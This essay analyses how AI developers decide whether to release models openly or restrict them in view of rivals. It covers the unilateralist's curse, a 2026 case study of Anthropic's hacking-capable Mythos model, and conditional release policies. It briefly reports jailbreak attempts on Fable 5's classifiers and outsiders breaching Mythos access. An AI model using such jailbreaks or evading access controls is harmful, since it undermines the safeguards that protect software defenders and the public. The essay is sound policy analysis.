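Meta published the first Llama weights in February 2023, while it trailed OpenAI and Google. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later gave reasons much like Qi's. In 2024 he wrote that Meta had to avoid being locked into "a competitor's closed ecosystem", quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Fortune (2025) reported that he also said releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to models. Meta makes its money from advertising. The Columbia Journalism Review adds that Meta, unlike Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had no cloud-computing service to host its models, so letting those companies run Llama suited it.

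Meta's policy on open release then became less clear. Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and that July Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* said the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family, as a closed product. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised that open models would come later.

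Meta was still behind in April 2026, so Qi's model seems to predict that it would publish. Meta may have chosen not to because it now hoped to sell its models. KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* describes subscriptions to Meta's AI agent as a possible new source of revenue. Another possible reason is that Chinese companies were already giving away strong models, so one more free model would have done less to lower the leaders' prices.

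In August Meta partly reversed course. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a laptop, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Zuckerberg argued that American open models should be the best in the world. Muse Spark 1.2 was due "in the coming weeks", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

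The open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2 came out more than nine weeks later, on October 15. Three days earlier, Meta had launched the stronger Muse Wonder as a closed model, with a premium version at $200 a month, as NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* reported. Meta therefore already had a better model to sell when it gave Muse Spark 1.2 away. The licence for the weights also limits commercial use, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

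This pattern fits the commercial theory well, but it also fits a safety policy. Meta says it gave the open version extra safety training and checked it against the release thresholds in its safety framework. An older model earns less than the newest one and probably adds less risk, so publishing it late makes sense under either motive. Outsiders could tell the two motives apart only if Meta held back a model that was dangerous but commercially worthless, or published one that was safe and still earning a lot.

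### Chinese developers and gpt-oss

The Chinese companies that dominate open-weight models are in roughly the position Qi describes. They trail the American leaders by some months, and a free model takes customers from companies that charge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 unsettled Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American models. Publishing the weights may also win foreign customers who would not send their data to servers in China but are willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers.

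Moonshot's case shows that Qi's assumption of no direct revenue is too strict. Few customers own enough chips to run K3, so many will pay someone to host it. Moonshot can sell that service, although other companies can host the same model and compete on price.

The same theory suggests that a Chinese developer would publish less if it took the lead, because it would have more to sell. A government could also keep the best models secret. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei warned that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army and security services. So a developer should not assume that China's best models are open.

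OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is harder to explain, because OpenAI was a leader at the time. But gpt-oss was not its best model. Even when retrained for harmful use, it scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on most tests.

A leader can lose less by publishing an older model's weights once a rival has published an equivalent. Suppose the leader earns $100 million a month from its best model and $20 million from an older one, and that publishing the older model's weights would lose three quarters of that model's sales, or $15 million. If a rival publishes an equivalent first and the older model's sales fall to $5 million, publishing costs the leader less than $4 million a month, and may keep some users on its software instead of the rival's. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all published strong models before gpt-oss came out, so OpenAI probably gave up little by releasing it.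 The calculation would be very different for OpenAI's best model.

Companies' statements about open weights are weaker evidence than what they publish. OpenAI and Google both signed the July 2026 letter, but Axios notes that they depend on selling access to closed models. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than publishing their best weights would have been. Anthropic was the only leading developer to decline. Amodei denied that it wanted to protect its business, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. His position suits a company that sells closed models, but that does not make his safety arguments wrong.

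### What publication gives rivals

A developer that publishes also helps its rivals build their next models. A researcher who studied nine language models similar to GPT-3 estimated how publication affected two groups that were trying to catch up with OpenAI: EleutherAI, which released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and Meta, which released OPT-175B, a replication of GPT-3, that May.

| What the group had or lacked | Model | Estimated effect | 90 percent range |
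|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training code, if it had been public | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months sooner | One to six months |
| OpenAI's training code, if it had been public | OPT-175B | Two weeks sooner | One to six weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings, which were public | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two weeks sooner | None to six weeks |
| Large, ready-made sets of training text, which it lacked | GPT-NeoX-20B | Four weeks later | One to ten weeks |

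These estimates are informed guesses. For the training code, the researcher looked at how long each project took and judged how much of the work existing code would have replaced. EleutherAI's volunteers, most of them part-time, worked on their code for about 14 months, and he estimates that existing code would have saved them two months. Meta's project log covers about 11 weeks, and he estimates a saving of two weeks. He attributes the difference to Meta's larger and more experienced staff. As a share of the time spent, the two savings are similar, at about 14 and 18 percent.

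Published training settings also save other developers money, because finding good values for settings such as how fast the model learns takes many trial runs. The researcher estimated that knowing GPT-3's settings saved 8 percent of the computing cost of replicating it, or about $440,000, with a range from 1 to 20 percent. He combined his own guess with that of someone who had trained large models, giving the expert's guess three times the weight. He then halved the result because other published settings would have helped anyway.

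Publishing the weights mattered less for building larger models. The open copies of GPT-3 arrived about two years after the original, by which time Google and DeepMind had already built better models. The researcher was 90 percent confident that open code released after such a delay would speed up the top developers by no more than a month. Published weights did help people find better uses for existing models.

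When a company that is behind publishes, it mainly helps others that are further behind, but a leader that publishes a new method may help its closest competitors. If a rival would have needed six months on average to build an equivalent and publication saves it two months, its hazard rate for building one rises from 0.17 to 0.25 a month. A developer should account for this help to rivals when it compares the options.

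Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, weakens the protection a developer gets from keeping everything private. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own closed model, Muse Spark. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*.

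Amodei argues that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The accusations come from the accused developers' competitors, and the number of exchanges does not show how much time those developers saved. But if Amodei is right, the estimates for GPT-3's code understate what a rival can now learn from a model whose developer publishes nothing.

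The choice between restricted access and public hosted access matters more for the race than it used to. A few dozen approved partners are much easier to watch than millions of customers. With public hosting, the developer can still limit how many questions each customer asks and close suspicious accounts. With open weights, a rival can generate as many answers as its own chips allow without the developer seeing it.

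### The unilateralist's curse

Commercial pressure is one reason to expect too many open releases. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe another, which would apply even if every developer cared only about the common good. When any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most favourable view of the action effectively decides for the group, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the action's value.

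Suppose a release is harmful, and each of *N* developers independently has a probability *p* of misjudging it as beneficial. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10 percent, that chance is 41 percent for five developers and 65 percent for ten.

In the fuller model, each party's estimate is the true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single party mistakenly goes ahead 16 percent of the time, and at least one party in a group of four does so about half the time. These mistakes happen even when no party is biased or selfish. Real developers also want profit, which makes a mistaken release even more likely.

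The risk of a mistaken release depends on how many developers have an equivalent model and could publish it. A developer with a long lead only has to worry about its own error. As rivals catch up, the chance that at least one developer releases mistakenly grows, even if each rival is just as careful as the leader.

The problem is worse when a release can't be undone. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, brought rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting a few of them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same and had not. The rabbits spread over huge areas and destroyed farmland. Similarly, it takes only one developer to make a model's weights permanently available. Suppose a mistaken open release does 12 months of harm, while a mistaken hosted release does one month of harm before the developer withdraws it. If there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of five developers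 releases by mistake, the expected harm is 4.9 months for open weights and 0.4 months for hosted access.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This would help when one developer has found a danger that the others missed. But talks take time, developers may not know who else has an equivalent model, and the evidence may itself be dangerous or commercially valuable. Developers can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

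A developer that can't talk to the others can instead correct its own estimate of a release's value. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most. Similarly, a developer can ask what it would believe about a release if it knew that every other capable developer had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which true values and estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A party acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two parties and 1 with four. In real decisions these quantities are rarely known so precisely, and a developer may not know how many others there are.

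The last approach is for each developer to follow the group's decision while keeping its own opinion. Developers could follow existing laws or customs, hold a vote, or each act only if they think a majority would approve. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote would approve a harmful release less than 1 percent of the time. American microbiologists set a precedent in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the following February, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

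Deference has problems too. National laws leave each country free to decide for itself, so the most optimistic country may allow the release. It is also unclear who should vote. If only developers with a capable model vote, this leaves out developers who thought such a model too dangerous to build, and everyone the release would affect. A developer can also vote while intending to release its model regardless of the result.

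Votes also work less well when the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose the five developers rely on the same safety tests, so that half the time they share a single judgement and otherwise they judge independently. The chance that at least one makes a mistaken release falls from 41 to 25 percent, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from under 1 percent to about 5. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is little better than one person's view. The commenter suggests that people should think independently but act together, and worries that pressure to conform will discourage independent thinking.

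The post argues that too much caution is the more common mistake, citing Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who met with hostility when he urged his colleagues to wash their hands. A rule that lets any member of a group block a release would create the same bias in the other direction. If a release is useful and each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is again 41 percent. Researchers would then lose models they need, and people who repair software would lose tools.

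Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but reply that people may remember the lone actors who were right better than those who were wrong. They also think past societies may have discouraged independent action so much that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often correct individual errors. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing, even with a hint of side effects, because later stages of testing are meant to catch them. Extra caution is needed where institutions don't correct errors, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong expected future AI to involve all three. By this reasoning, a hosted release needs less caution than an open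 one because the developer can still monitor and withdraw it.

### Keeping the choice open

Restricted access has value beyond the revenue it brings, because the developer can still publish the weights later. Suppose the developer sees a 70 percent chance that publishing would do 10 points of good and a 30 percent chance that it would do 20 points of harm, after allowing for what rivals will probably release. Publishing now is worth 7 − 6, or 1 point on average, which is better than never publishing. If three months of restricted access would show which case is true, but the delay would reduce the good to 8 points, then waiting and publishing only if it would do good is worth 0.7 × 8, or 5.6 points on average.

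At a hazard rate of 0.2 a month, there is a 45 percent chance that a rival publishes an equivalent model in those three months. If that happens, releasing the developer's own weights would do less good, say 3 points, and no further harm. With this possibility included, waiting is worth 4.0 points, still well above 1. Even if the three months would reveal a real danger only half the time, waiting is worth 2.4 points.

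If three months of restricted access would settle whether publishing would cause harm, the developer in this example should publish at once when it puts the chance of harm below about 18 percent. Without a rival, the threshold would be 9 percent. Competition therefore makes waiting less attractive, but waiting is still better when the developer is seriously unsure.

Qi reaches a similar conclusion about staged release. In that extension, a wider release increases both sales and harm, and reveals more about the risk. The best plan is to start narrow, which helps more when the harm is harder to predict. But a larger first-mover advantage shortens the narrow stage, because each month of limited access gives up more of the market.

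How long to restrict access depends on what the delay is meant to achieve. A few months may be enough to repair software flaws. Amodei warns that defending against an engineered virus could take years even in the best case, so a short delay would do little against that threat. A developer that waits may also be able to use better methods for making open models safe.

If a rival publishes its weights first, a developer that has restricted access to its model can widen access, publish its own weights or do nothing. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and published the weights of a later version in October (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It could not have gone from open to closed with Llama, because people all over the world already had copies.

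## A worked case: Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

In early 2026 Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It gave the model to selected organisations in April and released a version with safeguards to everyone two months later, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies were developing their own models. Enough information has since become public to compare what Anthropic could have known about these rivals with what they later did.

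### From training to general release

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Staff can use Mythos internally | |
| March 26 | A leak reveals the model | |
| April 7 | Restricted access for about 50 organisations | |
| April 8 | | Meta launches Muse Spark |
| April 14 | | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified users |
| April 23 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to paying customers |
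| May 7 | | OpenAI gives vetted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| June 2 | Access for about 150 more organisations | |
| June 9 | General release of Claude Fable 5 | |
| By October | | Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at one kind of hacking |

The first date comes from a discussion joanv started on the forum GreaterWrong. Anthropic published a report on its models' risks that same day, and people in the discussion asked whether the report should have covered Mythos.

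Outsiders learned of the model by accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One file, a draft announcement, described Mythos as fully trained, expensive to run and "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also set out a plan to give the model to defenders first.

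Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that plan. The company feared that similar abilities would soon reach people who would not use them safely, with severe results for economies, public safety and national security. Mythos Preview, the version it was offering, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

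The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They were to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, test their defences by attacking them, and fix what they found before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing any model of this class to the public.

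By June 2 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable and send those about hacking, and most of those about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gave its Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

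The two June statements are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that on June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and a week later it settled for strong ones. Anthropic admitted that Fable's classifiers would block some harmless requests, and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

### How far ahead the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately.

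For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. By the central estimates, the trend would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, so Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 by about three and a half months of progress at the trend rate.

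Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal. Some had relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks that could not show a difference because both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search at the time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked code library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

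More evidence came from simulated attacks on company networks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos would lead by at least this much almost one time in five even if the two models were equally good. Mythos also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defences, so the results show little about attacks on well-protected companies.

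These findings support Anthropic's decision to restrict access, but for a narrower reason than its announcement suggested. Stanislav Fort, who runs the security firm Aisle, told Axios in April that restricting a model makes more sense if the worry is that it can write exploits than if the worry is that it can find bugs. His company had found that widely available models could already spot some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

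Less skilled attackers were also a concern. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted an unnamed person who said Mythos could find more than earlier models while needing less detailed instructions. If so, the model may have mattered most to people who lacked the skill to get much out of the older ones.

### What Anthropic could know about rivals in April

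OpenAI was the closest competitor. In February it had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable at hacking, and started a programme giving verified defenders access to less restricted models. Its president, Greg Brockman, also said a large new base model, code-named Spud, would solve much harder problems. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* put Spud in the same class of larger models as Mythos.

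Two days after the Glasswing announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI would release a new model only to selected companies. It then corrected the story, because the restricted product was a separate security tool and nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company would release Spud. The original story suggested that both leading developers were holding back their best models, so each could wait without losing much to the other. The corrected version gave no reason to think OpenAI would hold back Spud.

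Outside experts expected the lead to be short. Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks said a model with similar abilities would be in circulation within weeks or months. If that means an average wait of two months, the hazard rate was 0.5 a month, and the chance of an equivalent release was 23 percent by April 23 and 64 percent by June 9.

Few companies could have ended the delay, however. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. Two graduate students copied GPT-2, but copying Mythos would have taken the money, chips and staff of a leading laboratory, so Anthropic had only perhaps half a dozen companies to watch.

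Meta was one of them, and it launched Muse Spark the day after the Glasswing announcement. But Muse Spark scored 0 percent on a benchmark of complete simulated attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview. The benchmark is too hard for a zero to show how far behind Meta was, but the two models were not equivalent, so this launch gave Anthropic no reason to hurry.

### When rivals caught up

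OpenAI came close within 16 days. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a model that was probably Spud, though it did not use that name. OpenAI rated the model High for hacking, one level below Critical, and gave it stricter classifiers than its predecessors had. The company released it straight to paying ChatGPT users. It said that access for other companies' software required different safeguards, and opened that access a day later.

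OpenAI limited access to the less restricted versions, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. On April 14 it offered verified users GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Willison (2026) took to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. On May 7 it gave vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a source told Axios was roughly on par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)). OpenAI's access programme was two months older than Glasswing, so OpenAI was not necessarily following Anthropic's example.

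It is also unclear whether the March leak made OpenAI hurry. GPT-5.5 came out four weeks later, which is too little time to train such a model but enough to bring forward a launch.

It is not known when Google caught up. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0 percent on the attack benchmark used for Muse Spark, but that Gemini model dated from the previous November. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was a Glasswing partner, so it could use Mythos Preview throughout the delay to protect its own software.

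GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos. *"I take responsibility"* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. On June 2 Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class in six to 12 months. One company's near match after four months does not refute a forecast about many companies, but a defender who had counted on having at least six months would have been unprepared.

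Defenders therefore had about six months between the Glasswing announcement and an open-weight model of nearly the same ability. Fable 5's general release in June did not necessarily end this head start, because its classifiers were meant to block access to its hacking abilities. The classifiers seem to have been fairly strong. Outsiders who were offered a reward spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards in general, and found none. However, AISI made some progress towards one in a short test.

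### What the delay cost, and other explanations for it

In October 2026 Amodei described the delay as a sacrifice, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned Anthropic's safety record. He wrote that Anthropic had models of this class in February, that releasing them to everyone would have been far more rational economically, and that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In return, he said, many companies had secured their systems before such models became widely available. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which reprints the reply, thezvi agrees that the decisions Amodei listed were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

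Some evidence supports Amodei's account. From April 23, customers who wanted the best model on general sale could buy GPT-5.5, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on most of the tests OpenAI published, although Opus did better on one important coding test. Anthropic had a stronger model but was not selling it to these customers.

The size of the lost lead is less certain. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports an analysis by Ramez Naam that put Mythos only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models in general ability, though the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis showed much. Anthropic also kept some of the benefit of its lead, since its own staff could use Mythos from February and competitors could not collect the model's answers to train on. The company was also growing quickly without Mythos, and by April its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, more than three times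 the figure at the end of 2025.

One rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to the public. Big Technology raised this only as a question, but several facts fit it. The leaked draft described the model as expensive to run. Once their free use ran out, partners paid $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) for Mythos Preview, compared with $30 for GPT-5.5 and $50 for Fable 5. Anthropic also planned to include Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it later when capacity allowed.

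Scarce computing power would explain a high price or a waiting list better than it explains a list of approved defenders. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview at $125 to anyone willing to pay. The price cut does suggest that Anthropic spent some of the time before June making the model cheaper to run. If so, the delay cost Anthropic less than Amodei implied, because the company could not have served all the customers it turned away.

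Others suspected that the restricted release was meant as publicity. Sam Altman called it "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), and later announced a restricted release of his own. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not test. The complaint was reasonable in early April, when most of the evidence came from Anthropic and from partners using the model free of charge.

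The argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger for publicity became weaker once AISI and Epoch published their results. The leak also shows that, before any public reaction to the model, Anthropic had already chosen to start with defenders, although the leaked document was draft marketing material and reveals little about private motives. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, but a company can gain publicity from a real danger, and the tests of exploit writing suggest that this danger was real.

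### Which facts about rivals would have changed the best choice

GPT-5.5 is the main reason to think Anthropic should have released Mythos sooner. Suppose a general release in April, with the safeguards available then, would have done 5 units of harm a month, and that GPT-5.5 allowed 3 of those units anyway from April 23. Under those assumptions, waiting until June 9 prevented 5 units a month for 16 days and 2 a month for the next 47 days, or 5.7 units in total. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5.5 too, waiting would have prevented 10.4 units.

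The numbers are invented, but they show how a rival's release can remove almost half the benefit of a delay without making the delay pointless. If GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos, the last 47 days of the delay would have prevented nothing, and Anthropic should have released its model as soon as its safeguards were as good as OpenAI's. But Mythos was still clearly better at exploits, so waiting for stronger safeguards seems justified. GPT-5.5 did not lead to a disaster, but it was the weaker model, it had safeguards, and defenders were already making repairs. The lack of a disaster is therefore weaker evidence that the fears were exaggerated than some critics took it to be.

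After Fable's release, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic understood the reason to be a narrow jailbreak that had revealed a few minor flaws, and replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. That argument alone did not end the dispute. According to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, the government lifted most of the controls after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered officials earlier access to its models. A regulator may therefore not accept a developer's defence that a rival's model can do the same things.

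Delaying beyond June would have added little protection, because GPT-5.5 was already public and Fable's classifiers blocked most hacking requests, and Anthropic would have lost a good deal more of its lead. A longer delay would have made sense if OpenAI had been far behind and no open-weight equivalent had been likely for a year or more. Defenders could then have worked through more of the 10,000 flaws while hardly anyone could exploit them.

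The stronger criticism is that too few defenders had access. If an open-weight equivalent was likely by autumn, defenders had about six months to prepare, and for the first eight weeks Anthropic gave access to only about 50 organisations. Power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until June. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools.

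Adding partners faster had its own risks. Outsiders from an online forum got into Mythos in April despite the restrictions (thezvi, *AI #165*). If each partner has an independent 0.5 percent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach is 22 percent with 50 partners and 63 percent with 200. Each new partner also needed computing power and security checks. Finding more flaws also helps little when nobody has time to fix them.

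Even so, Anthropic could detect and shut off a breach at a partner, but it could not detect or stop misuse of an open-weight model. Admitting the operators of power, water and hospital systems in April or early May would probably have been worth the added risk if Anthropic expected a comparable open-weight model by autumn, but the slower expansion would have been the better choice if it expected to stay two years ahead.

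## Writing a release policy that allows for rivals

As events unfolded, Anthropic worked out how to release Mythos. A developer can instead write a policy in advance, so that its staff, its rivals and the public know what it will do with a dangerous model. The policy has to account for what rivals might do, but it cannot give the right answer for every situation.

### Why no policy covers every case

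One obstacle to writing such a policy is the number of possible cases. Suppose a policy grades a new model on five dangerous abilities, at three levels each, and puts each of four rivals in one of five positions, from having no equivalent model to having published its weights. That makes 3⁵ × 5⁴, or about 152,000 cases. A general rule can cover many of them at once, such as withholding a model whenever rivals are likely enough to do the same. But the developer often doesn't know the inputs such a rule needs when it has to decide.

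Information about rivals' unreleased models is the hardest input to obtain. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using a model stronger than any it sold, called Model 2, and had no plans to release it (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Outsiders could not tell from the published test results how far ahead it was. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* put Model 2 only about a month of progress ahead on one index of capability. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, and thezvi guessed that it was several releases ahead for internal work. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

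Developers also have reasons to hide this evidence. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster (statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If he is right, a developer whose release policy depends on rivals' progress needs information that careful rivals should keep private.

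Some policies omit dangerous abilities because developers did not expect them or did not think them serious enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. None covers hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, so the gap seems to have done little harm, but that decision did not come from the policy. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation only in the third version of its framework, in September 2025.

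Even an ability that everyone foresees can be hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, probably because of automation. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine, and a year at twice that rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February 2026, and concedes in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

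Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, but a rule that depends on the threshold could lead to different decisions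 depending on which statement a reader relies on.

Finally, rivals read the policy and adapt to it, so it can change the behaviour it was written to respond to. If A promises to hold its model back for as long as A is clearly ahead, B gains by appearing further behind than it is, and could catch up unnoticed. If A promises to publish its weights as soon as B does, B may decide that publishing is no longer worthwhile, which could make everyone safer.

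### When two policies depend on each other

Rivals may have conditional release policies of their own. If developers A and B each follow a simple rule that depends on the other's decision, the two rules can leave the outcome undecided or contradict each other, even if each makes sense alone.

| A's rule | B's rule | Outcomes that fit both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Release if B releases, otherwise hold | Release if A releases, otherwise hold | Both release, or both hold |
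| Release if B holds, otherwise hold | Release if A holds, otherwise hold | Only A releases, or only B does |
| Release if B holds, otherwise hold | Release if A releases, otherwise hold | None |

In the first row, each developer copies the other's release decision. Both models could end up public, or neither could, and either outcome would follow the policies, so someone who read both policies could not predict which would happen.

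The third row is a contradiction. A might be a company that publishes open weights for researchers and sees no point in doing so when someone else already has. B might be a company that publishes only when an equivalent is available, because its own release then adds little risk. If neither has released, A's rule requires A to release. B's rule then requires B to release too, which means A should not have released. If A withdraws its model, B must withdraw as well, and they are back where they started. With hosted models, this cycle could in theory repeat forever. Open weights can't be withdrawn, so the cycle stops after two steps, with both models public and A's rule broken.

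The standard answer to such cycles in game theory is to let players choose at random. Any game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium if the players can do this with suitable probabilities. But a company would find it hard to explain to a regulator that it released a dangerous model because of a random draw, and a rival could not check that the draw used the stated probabilities.

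A simpler remedy is to make each rule depend on what the other developer has already released, rather than on what it is deciding or expected to do. Both rules in the third row then produce a decision on any given day. In the first row, two developers that start by holding will keep holding, since neither has a release to copy.

If two developers each plan to withhold a model unless the other releases an equivalent, both could end up releasing because one wrongly believes the other already has. Suppose that each month each developer has a 2 percent chance of making this mistake. Over a year there are 24 chances for it to happen, so the chance that both release by mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or 38 percent. A conditional policy therefore has to specify what counts as proof that a rival has released an equivalent model.

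### Fixed rules and discretion

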